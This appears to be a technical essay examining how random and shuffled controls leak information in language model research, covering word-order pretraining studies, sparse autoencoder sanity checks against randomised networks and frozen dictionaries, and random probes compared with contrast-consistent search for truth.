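The first six gaps average 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 on the earlier tests. Ravishankar and colleagues grouped these six after seeing the results, but the average over all eight tasks is still 6.5. Both sets of tests used the same pretrained models, with the same leaks, so the larger gaps must come from the tasks. One example is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." A reader of English needs the word order to know who explained the theory, and therefore who "he" is.

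GLUE's low demands partly explain why the gap is small, but they don't remove the leaks from the control. If leaks were its only flaw, a control without them would show gaps at least as large as those in the table.

Ravishankar and colleagues also found evidence that shuffled models don't learn word order from fine-tuning alone. They took the model pretrained without position embeddings, gave it new random ones and fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. Scores improved only on MNLI, a textual inference task, and adding random noise also raised the score there slightly. Since fine-tuning was not enough to teach this model to use positions, the shuffled models must have learned to use them in pretraining, though fine-tuning may still have taught them which orders matter.

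It is uncertain how much the leaks raise the word-shuffled model's GLUE score. Ravishankar and colleagues' subword-shuffled models were too small to fine-tune, so they have no GLUE scores for comparison. The block-shuffled model offers a hint, because shuffling a block of 500 words leaves a given pair of neighbors next to each other in their original order only 0.2 percent of the time. Its gap is 9.6 points, almost three times that of the sentence-shuffled model. But mixing several sentences also obscures which words belong together, so some of the additional 6.3 points are unrelated to word order.

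*Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested the shuffled models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". Their results differed only slightly from the normal model's, as did those of the model trained on words drawn from the whole corpus. That last model had almost no word order to learn from, so leaked word order is unlikely to explain why the differences were so small, and the analogies probably need little word order. Zhao and colleagues list both explanations and consider the question unsettled.

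### Recovering order from unordered words

All the routes described so far depend on how the researcher shuffles. But the words themselves also carry information about their order, since "the", "mat", "on", "cat", "sat" and "the" can be arranged into few sensible sentences. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the order a trained language model can recover from the words.

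In one experiment, GPT-2 scored all 5,040 possible orders of the last seven tokens in a passage. It ranked the true order as most likely 83 percent of the time, and 91 percent of the time when only five tokens were unordered. The passages came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's own training data, so memorisation may have helped.

This result limits how much uncertainty the shuffle can create. Choosing at random among 5,040 orders involves log₂ 5,040, or 12.3 bits. Fano's inequality bounds the remaining uncertainty by the error rate e, here 0.17:

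H(order | words, context) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂ 5,039 ≈ 0.66 + 2.09 = 2.75 bits

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For seven different words, at least three quarters of the 12.3 bits can therefore be recovered from the words and the preceding text.

Whole sentences have too many possible word orders to score one by one. Whitammer and colleagues developed a search that repeatedly cuts a sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeping a change if GPT-2 gives the result a higher probability. They measured similarity to the original with BLEU, which counts matching runs of words and gives 100 for a perfect match. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, the recovered order scored 77.4 for sentences of 5 to 9 words and 31.4 for those of 40 to 49 words. Shorter sentences are easier to restore, and their words are also more likely to stay next to their original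 neighbors by chance when shuffled.

They then tested a normally trained BERT on GLUE. On MNLI it scored 83.7 percent with the test sentences in their original word order, 65.5 with random order and 79.4 with the recovered order. On CoLA, where many examples are ungrammatical to begin with, the correlation with the correct answers was 58.2, 0.4 and 39.2 respectively. A large drop on randomly ordered input can therefore show that a model relies on word order even when the order adds little information beyond the words themselves.

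In Shannon's sense, a control that keeps the words of a short English sentence together always carries some information about their order, but a model may not be able to use it. GPT-2 can unscramble sentences because it learned from normal text which orders are likely, while a model trained only on perfectly shuffled text has no examples of normal order to learn from. Sinha and colleagues add that even if a model could infer an order, it would be only the most probable one, whereas syntax concerns the actual order.

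Fine-tuning, however, supplies examples of normal order. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) took a GPT-2 model pretrained on shuffled English and trained it on 100,000 pairs of shuffled and original sentences to restore the original. On transcribed speech, with sentences of about 12 words, the model restored about 23 percent of them exactly. This exact-match rate understates what the model learned, because scrambled sentences often have several valid orders, as Kang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also compared grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. On a scale from 0 to 1, the restored sentences matched the originals at 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the shuffled input. On literary sentences averaging 47 words, exact restoration fell almost to zero.

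### Shuffled text as a control in 2025 and 2026

In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) reused Sinha and colleagues' shuffling algorithm to study how language models learn verbs. They trained small models on speech addressed to children in its original form, in a shuffled form, and in a form that keeps the grammar but replaces the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around each verb. Models trained on the shuffled form were the least accurate on tests of verb meaning. For nouns, replacing the surrounding words lowered accuracy more than shuffling did.

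The corpus has about 3 million sentences and 10 million tokens, or a little over three tokens per sentence, so shuffled words must very often land next to their original neighbors by chance. This leak can only hide damage, so it can't explain why shuffling did the most damage for verbs, but it could contribute to the opposite result for nouns. The verb tests used normal sentences, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on shuffled ones. This alone could lower the model's score and make the damage look worse.

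Some recent work shuffles text after splitting it into subwords. In an example from *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), "case" is split into "ca" and "se", which end up in different parts of the sentence. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) instead shuffles whole words to preserve their internal structure. This suits a study of how easily models learn different word orders, because the parts of words should stay the same across conditions.

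Several studies of learnability also apply one fixed reordering to all sentences of a given length, as Sinha and colleagues' fixed seed could do. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) chose such a shuffle because it is reversible, so it disrupts only the text's local structure and preserves the total information. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise notes that another fixed rule can restore the original sentences. This makes the method useful for testing which languages are hard for a model to learn, but unreliable as a control meant to remove word order, because a model able to learn the rule would still have access to all the original order information.

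Similar problems arise when a normally trained model reads shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gives reasoning models a worked solution to a competition mathematics problem and asks for the answer. Shuffling the solution's words left accuracy between 62 and 90 percent, while replacing them with random words brought it below 3 percent. The paper concludes that order above the word level is largely dispensable for extracting answers. Whitammer and colleagues' results suggest that the models may instead partly recover the order from the words.

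A shuffled control can also carry almost no useful signal in practice. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) trains models on artificial sequences generated by simple rules before training them to predict a chemical property. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence preserved its length and token counts but removed the whole benefit of this pretraining for all five kinds of sequence. The information that survived the shuffle had no measurable use for the task, so using the shuffled version as a baseline does not understate the effect.

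## Randomised networks and random dictionaries in sparse autoencoder tests

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches a network's activations for features without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the coefficients:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

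x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and there are usually many times more of them than x has dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that x̂ stays close to x while few coefficients are active. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficient a *latent*, and hope that each latent corresponds to one concept the network uses.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the latents against, so researchers score autoencoders indirectly. One measure, explained variance, is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. In another, automated interpretability scoring, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. The latent's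 score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Random controls can show whether high scores depend on anything learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network and trained ordinary autoencoders on it, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept a trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. Both groups found that their controls scored close to the fully trained versions, but each control still had a trained part.

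### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia language models in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a re-randomised model, with Gaussian noise in place of every weight
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained token embeddings
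- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh Gaussian vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the trained version's scores overlap with those of the three randomised versions, while the noise control scores near chance. Explained variance and similar measures show broadly the same pattern. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered learned computation, but they do not claim that autoencoders on trained models fail to recover it.

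The noise control keeps nearly all of the trained weights but scores near chance. The randomised models score high even though they have no trained weights, except for the embeddings in one version. A high score therefore depends much more on having a fixed vector for each token than on having trained weights.

### Single-token latents

A random network gives the token "papers" an arbitrary vector but uses the same one every time the token occurs. Each transformer block adds its output to a running sum, so this vector remains part of the activations at every layer. An autoencoder can devote a latent to the vector, and a language model can easily describe a latent that fires on one word. Zhang and Bowman's probes could identify neighbouring words from an untrained LSTM for a similar reason.

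The latents in Heap and colleagues' appendix fit this explanation. They show three for each randomised version of the largest model, and in the examples given, each of the nine fires on a single token. One fires on "lat" in the unrelated words "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Of the three latents from the trained model, one fires on "Security" and another on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

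To measure this, Heap and colleagues take the passages that activate a latent most strongly and work out the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires evenly across eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, average entropy rises from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it tends to be lower and does not rise in this way. The noise control has high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature. The versions are easiest to tell apart when entropy and interpretability are plotted together. In the randomised models, latents that fire on many tokens tend to have poor descriptions, and in the noise control nearly all latents do. Only the trained model has latents that fire on many tokens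 and still fit their descriptions.

The average score doesn't show these latents separately. Training may even push the average both up and down, by adding abstract latents that are harder to describe and leaving fewer easy single-token ones. A difference near zero between the trained and random averages would then be the net result of opposing effects, like the difference between a trained sentence encoder and a random one.

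Like other untrained networks, the random model is the right control for measuring what training added, but not for testing whether latents correspond to anything recognisable in the text. The noise control contains almost no signal, but it would be a poor choice for measuring the effect of training. It lacks token identity, which is a nuisance variable here, so subtracting its score would attribute every single-token latent to training.

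### Other things a random network keeps

Random weights also preserve sparse structure in the input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz + noise, where D holds the directions and z is mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients. This goes a little further than the fact that a random map keeps the input's information, because the form that a sparse autoencoder looks for survives as well.

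Heap and colleagues also found that random networks may create some of this structure. They passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, and trained autoencoders on both the inputs and the outputs. On the inputs, the autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. On the outputs, the difference was much smaller. A good reconstruction score may therefore come partly from the architecture, which would be a nuisance effect rather than a leak. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

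The re-randomised models also retain some information from training. Heap and colleagues drew the new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and found that these models resembled the trained one more closely than the model at initialisation did. They suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. If so, the model at initialisation is the less informative control.

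### One-layer and board-game models

According to Heap and colleagues, earlier work by Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a clearer difference between the interpretability scores of a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. The gaps are also larger in small Pythia models, but the reason is uncertain. One possible reason is dictionary size. The autoencoder for the 70-million-parameter Pythia has about 33,000 latents, too few to give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary its own latent, while the autoencoder for the largest model has 262,000. However, on the one-billion-parameter Pythia, an autoencoder with only about 4,000 latents got interpretability scores similar to those of much larger ones, so dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

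Board games give a sharper contrast because researchers know what the network should represent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on lists of chess moves. "Coverage" measures how well single latents classify properties of the board, and "board reconstruction" measures how well sets of highly precise latents predict those properties in new games.

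| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best autoencoders, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoders, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the random transformer's score removes about a quarter of the coverage and almost none of the board reconstruction. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language are rare and line up with sparse structure in the text, which may not hold for chess. A simpler explanation is token identity, since a latent for a single token cannot reconstruct the board when one move gives little information about where the other pieces are.

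Controls also leak on properties of the board that can be predicted without tracking it. Probes on the random transformer reached 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number and the notation. At the trained transformer's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, the autoencoders still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Leaving out pieces on their starting squares lowered this score to 0.01.

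Shi and colleagues also mention a benchmark score, targeted probe perturbation, on which autoencoders for a random language model beat those for a trained one. The score is relative to the accuracy of the model's own probes, which start much lower in the random model. A control may therefore score higher than the real condition on such a measure simply because its score is relative to a different probe accuracy.

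### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Their autoencoders have 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random dictionary directions that never change. The encoder trains as usual.
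- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder directions, so chance decides what each latent responds to. The activation thresholds and the decoder train as usual.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions, which may move during training as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

Besides measuring explained variance and interpretability, they tested the latents with sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and trained a probe on that latent alone. In causal editing, they copied some latents' values from one input to another. For example, if they copied values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact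 and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), though no single baseline achieves all three results. The table gives their scores for BatchTopK, one of the autoencoder designs they tested, with an average of 160 active latents.

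| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.554 on causal editing. The 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.659 on sparse probing. For interpretability, the closest figure in the detailed results is 0.88, also from the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents score above 0.7 on interpretability.

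The baselines differ in the same way on reconstruction. In JumpReLU autoencoders, the frozen decoder reached an explained variance of 0.58 and the frozen encoder about 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoder. The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders therefore depends largely on the soft-frozen decoder, the only baseline whose directions can move.

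### The floor of each score

Korznikov and colleagues express the gaps as percentages of the trained score, which understates them. Guessing scores 0.5 in sparse probing, so the trained autoencoder's 0.721 is a gain of 0.221. The frozen decoder scores 0.029 lower than the trained autoencoder, which is 4 percent of the trained score but 13 percent of the gain. Subtracting the frozen decoder's score would remove the other 87 percent of the gain, and subtracting the frozen encoder's would remove 62 percent.

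An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to change the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. One baseline for Llama-3-8B had collapsed in training, with an explained variance of zero and chance accuracy in sparse probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained autoencoders for that model scored only about 0.53, so there was hardly any effect for a control to match. The scores at layer 19 of Gemma are also all close to 0.5, so Shi and colleagues regard layer 12 as the informative comparison for this test.

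If the floor at layer 12 is about 0.5, the frozen decoder removes a quarter of the trained autoencoder's gain in causal editing and the frozen encoder removes about two thirds. The soft-frozen decoder removes all of it.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained autoencoders score significantly higher than the baselines. They ran 30 comparisons for each measure, across two autoencoder designs, three layers and five baselines (counting different starting directions separately). The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of sparse probing and 20 of causal editing. The other ten causal editing comparisons were all six with the soft-frozen decoder and four at layer 19 of Gemma. With three random seeds per condition, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that a baseline matches the trained autoencoder.

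### How random the baselines are

Each frozen baseline fixes one half of the autoencoder and trains the other on real activations. With 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the trained half has about 170 million weights.

The interpretability and sparse probing scores use only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder, so its 0.692 in sparse probing comes from trained latents whose output directions are random. The frozen-encoder baseline is stricter for these two scores because the encoder learns only its activation thresholds. It scores lower on both than the baselines in the headline comparison.

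Latents remain informative even when their encoder directions are random. A random direction can predict sentiment on new text because Gemma's activations encode sentiment, and some of the 73,728 directions are bound to pick up part of it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, but a correlation that existed only by chance in the training examples would disappear on new ones. The frozen encoder's 0.638 therefore reflects both real information in the network and the advantage of choosing among many latents.

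The starting directions can carry information too. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of Gemma's activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. These directions tend to point where the activations vary most. Compared with uniformly random directions, they raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 and the sparse probing score from 0.669 to 0.692. The paper uses whichever starting distribution worked best for each baseline. This is reasonable for finding a demanding baseline, but a researcher looking for an uninformative one would do the opposite.

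The soft-frozen decoder is the least random of the three. Let u be the starting direction of a latent and y the direction of a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector

w = 0.8u + 0.6y

also has length 1. Its cosine with u is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with y is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given feature is typically about 0.02. A latent can therefore start with no relation to a feature and end up strongly aligned with it.

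Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint all but rules out learning features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within cosine 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a sound bound on exact alignment, since a latent can only point straight at a feature inside its permitted region. It does not limit partial alignment, and several partly aligned latents can add up to a good one. If k latents have starting directions at right angles to one another and to y, and each turns towards y as far as it can, their sum has a cosine with y of

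0.6k / √(0.36k² + 0.64k)

which is 0.73 for two latents and 0.83 for four. Causal editing changes many latents together, so it could benefit from such combinations.

The paper's tests with tighter limits show how much small movements of the decoder directions matter. The table also includes the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which is the limiting case where no movement is allowed.

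| Minimum cosine with start | Best cosine with a feature at right angles | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare only the constrained and fully trained decoders here, and take the stable sparse probing and causal editing scores as a sign that these tests are insensitive to the constraint. Causal editing looks quite sensitive once the frozen decoder is included. Letting the decoder directions turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) recovers three quarters of the difference between the frozen and fully trained decoders. Sparse probing shows no such trend, which is expected because its score does not use the decoder.

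They chose the limit of 0.8 because they had seen ordinary autoencoders behave similarly. After 5 percent of training, one had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved. They take this as evidence that autoencoders reconstruct well without discovering features. But it also means the soft-frozen decoder closely resembles a normal autoencoder early in training, so it is a doubtful stand-in for one that has learned nothing.

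### Weak metrics or informative baselines

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot certify that features are meaningful, and describe their results as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Another explanation is that the baselines score well because they have learned something. Shi and colleagues take a position between these two, noting that the baselines' unfrozen parts are still trained, so the baselines do not remove all learning, and that the results limit what the scores can establish about learned directions.

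Explained variance is a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found the true features, and there is good evidence for this that does not depend on the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders of matching size on them. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine similarity of 0.8, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three designs 7 to 9 percent, with an explained variance of about 0.71.

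Shi and colleagues describe similar evidence from Chanin's audit of benchmark scores. On artificial data, single-latent probing accuracy was above 0.99 for autoencoders whose average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another score, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders ranked above a dictionary made of true directions with exact coefficients.

At least one test does separate frozen dictionaries from trained ones, however. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. The experiment tests whether editing a few latents can reproduce the effect of swapping in activations from a different prompt. A decoder frozen at its random initial values did markedly worse than trained dictionaries, so the trained encoder could not make up for the decoder's random directions.

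An autoencoder with both halves random would help separate the two explanations for the scores on language models. If its scores stayed close to those of a trained autoencoder, learning could not explain them. If they fell towards the floor, the trained halves must have produced much of the frozen baselines' success. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully random autoencoders with trained ones on CLIP, a model that processes images, but only by looking at the images that activated each latent. Some trained latents in two of the four layers were clearer, while many in the other two remained ambiguous.

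*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes close to such a test for sparse probing. It builds a dictionary directly from a language model's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn final activations into predictions of the next token, with no additional training. This dictionary kept 92 to 100 percent of a trained autoencoder's above-chance accuracy, so sparse probing evidently does not require a trained autoencoder. But the unembedding matrix is learned during the language model's training, so the dictionary is not random, and its success does not show that arbitrary directions would do as well.

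Measures with a clearer target do detect what a dictionary has learned. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) initialised another dictionary-learning method with a trained TopK decoder. The recovery score on out-of-distribution data started at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds of learning. With a random dictionary, the score started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

Another possible measure is whether the same latents reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as recurring if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. Autoencoders for a randomly initialised GPT-2 could also get high interpretability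 scores, but their latents did not recur, so recurrence separates the trained network from the random one where interpretability scores may not. The lack of recurrence in the random network is a little puzzling, because its token vectors are fixed, and autoencoders with latents for the same common tokens might be expected to find similar directions. Perhaps autoencoders trained from different seeds learn latents for different tokens or mix several tokens into one latent.

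Tests of whether features recur also need a random baseline, because large random dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each stability score with the score expected from random dictionaries. When training was short, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5 percent of this random baseline.

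Applied to the frozen baselines, a test of this kind would have to compare latents by when they fire rather than by their directions, because two frozen decoders with different seeds have unrelated directions by construction. Even two soft-frozen latents that have both turned as far as they can towards the same feature, and both respond to it, typically have a cosine of only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), well below Gerasimov and colleagues' threshold.

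## Random directions in probes for truth

In some experiments on truth, a single random direction does well even when it isn't picked from thousands, because preprocessing removes from the activations most of what is unrelated to truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

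1. Complete each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the constant effect of the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to turn the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. The loss is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.
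4. Answer "Yes" if p⁺ is larger than p⁻.

If the probe has weights θ and the normalised activations are φ⁺ and φ⁻, then p⁺ is larger than p⁻ whenever θᵀ(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of the projection of φ⁺ − φ⁻ onto θ.

The loss doesn't determine which side of a direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both options on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. This choice alone raises chance accuracy slightly. Most of their test sets had 400 balanced questions, on which random guessing averages about 52 percent when the better sign is chosen afterwards.

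Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 percent for a supervised probe. Burns and colleagues also tried the direction along which the differences vary most (the top principal component). It averaged 70.1 percent, about 95 percent of CCS's gain over 50 percent, without using the CCS loss. Emmons (2023) concludes in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that nearly all of the performance comes from the contrast pairs.

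### Roger's random probes

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared CCS with untrained probes that had the same random starting weights. He used two of the original models: UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model specialised for answering questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. For each model, he kept the original datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent accuracy, and he ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

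The random probes averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets, and CCS did better. In a reply to Roger's post, Burns estimated that where random directions did best, they reached roughly 75 percent and CCS 95 percent. He called this a large margin because CCS makes one-fifth as many errors. He also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled that they were close to chance in one earlier test.

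The 75 percent is not comparable with CCS's overall average of 71.2, which includes many datasets that Roger's filter would exclude. On the datasets that pass the filter, CCS scores 45 points above a floor of 50 and 20 points above the random probes, so using the random probes as the baseline instead of 50 removes 56 percent of the gain.

### A toy model of the differences

Pairing the statements removes most of the variation that would normally prevent a random direction from separating true statements from false ones. Both versions of a question share its topic, wording and length, so these effects largely cancel in the difference between them. The normalisation removes the average effect of "Yes" and "No". The remaining variation is mainly whatever distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one, plus noise.

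A toy model shows how much this helps. Suppose each difference is

difference = y·m + noise

where y is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is, m is a fixed truth vector, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of d dimensions. Half of the answers are "Yes".

Along a random unit direction u, the truth signal m has size m·u and the noise has standard deviation s. If the length of m is s√d and d is large, the ratio g = m·u/s approximately follows a standard normal distribution across random directions. If z is the noise on one item along u, divided by s, then with the better sign chosen, the item is misclassified only when z points against the signal and |z| exceeds |g|. Since z and g have the same distribution, |z| is larger half of the time, and z points the wrong way half of the time, so the average error rate is 1/4 and the average accuracy is 75 percent.

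For other lengths of m, the average is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(|m| / (s√d))

The best direction points along m and has an accuracy of Φ(|m|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses 1,024 dimensions, the same number as UnifiedQA's activations have.

| Length of m, in units of s | Random direction | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 84.1 |
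| 3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | nearly 100 |
| 32 | 75.0 | nearly 100 |
| 96 | 89.8 | nearly 100 |

At a length of 3, truth is almost perfectly separable, but a random direction barely beats guessing. A random direction does well only when truth makes up a large part of the total variation. When it reaches 75 percent accuracy, truth accounts for half of the average squared length of the differences. The model matches Roger's figure because the length was chosen to match it, so the match is no evidence that real activations follow the model.

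At this length, the accuracy of random directions also varies widely, spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. One direction in ten scores above 95 percent, and the mean of ten random probes has a standard error of about 4.6 points. An unsupervised search can easily find an accurate direction on such data. Drawing ten random directions and keeping the one along which the differences vary most would give 95.5 percent accuracy on average, using labels only to choose the sign.

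The toy model also helps explain another of Roger's results. He ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. He took this as evidence of many truth-like features. Burns suspected instead that many different planes can separate two well-separated clusters. The toy model has only one truth vector, yet up to 378 mutually perpendicular directions could each score 95 percent, because each needs only a small share of m. Roger also found that deleting the difference between the average true and average false activations reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, which is consistent with a single truth vector.

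*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when the answers are imbalanced, and points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on balanced data. If 90 percent of the answers in the toy model are "Yes", the normalisation subtracts most of the truth signal from the "Yes" items along with the effect of the word. A random direction then averages 59 percent accuracy instead of 75, although the best direction is still almost perfect.

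### What a random direction controls for

Roger recommended that future work compare its results with those of random probes instead of with 50 percent, and Burns agreed. But the right baseline depends on what the experiment is meant to find out.

| Question | Suitable comparison | Use of a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is truth linearly separable in these data? | Guessing, about 50 percent | Leaky control |
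| Did the search find a better direction than chance would? | Many random directions on the same data | Suitable control |
| Does the model use the direction? | Changing the activations and observing the output | Not a test of this by itself |

The leak is a problem when the question is whether truth is separable in the representation. If a random direction reaches 75 percent accuracy, that is evidence that the differences contain information about truth, and subtracting its score counts that evidence against the representation. When judging the search for a direction, the 25 points above chance belong in the control, because anyone can get them without searching. Roger was asking about the search, so his baseline suits his purpose.

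Even then, the average random score is less informative than the whole distribution. In the toy model, a search that reaches 95 percent is 20 points above the average, but a tenth of random directions do at least as well. Agreement between runs can supplement accuracy. Roger found that CCS runs with different seeds usually arrived at similar directions, and considered even a cosine similarity of 0.4 large. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no matter how clearly the data separate true from false.

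*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses Roger's random probe as a floor because it does not learn from the input data. That is a reason to use it for judging the search, but it does not make the probe's score a floor.

Their experiments also show that a probe that beats random directions hasn't necessarily found truth. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On the model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 percent. The principal component, a clustering method and many of the CCS runs separated the two words instead. Both versions of each pair contained the same extra word, so its direct effect should have cancelled out. Evidently the word also changed how the activations for "positive" and "negative" differed.

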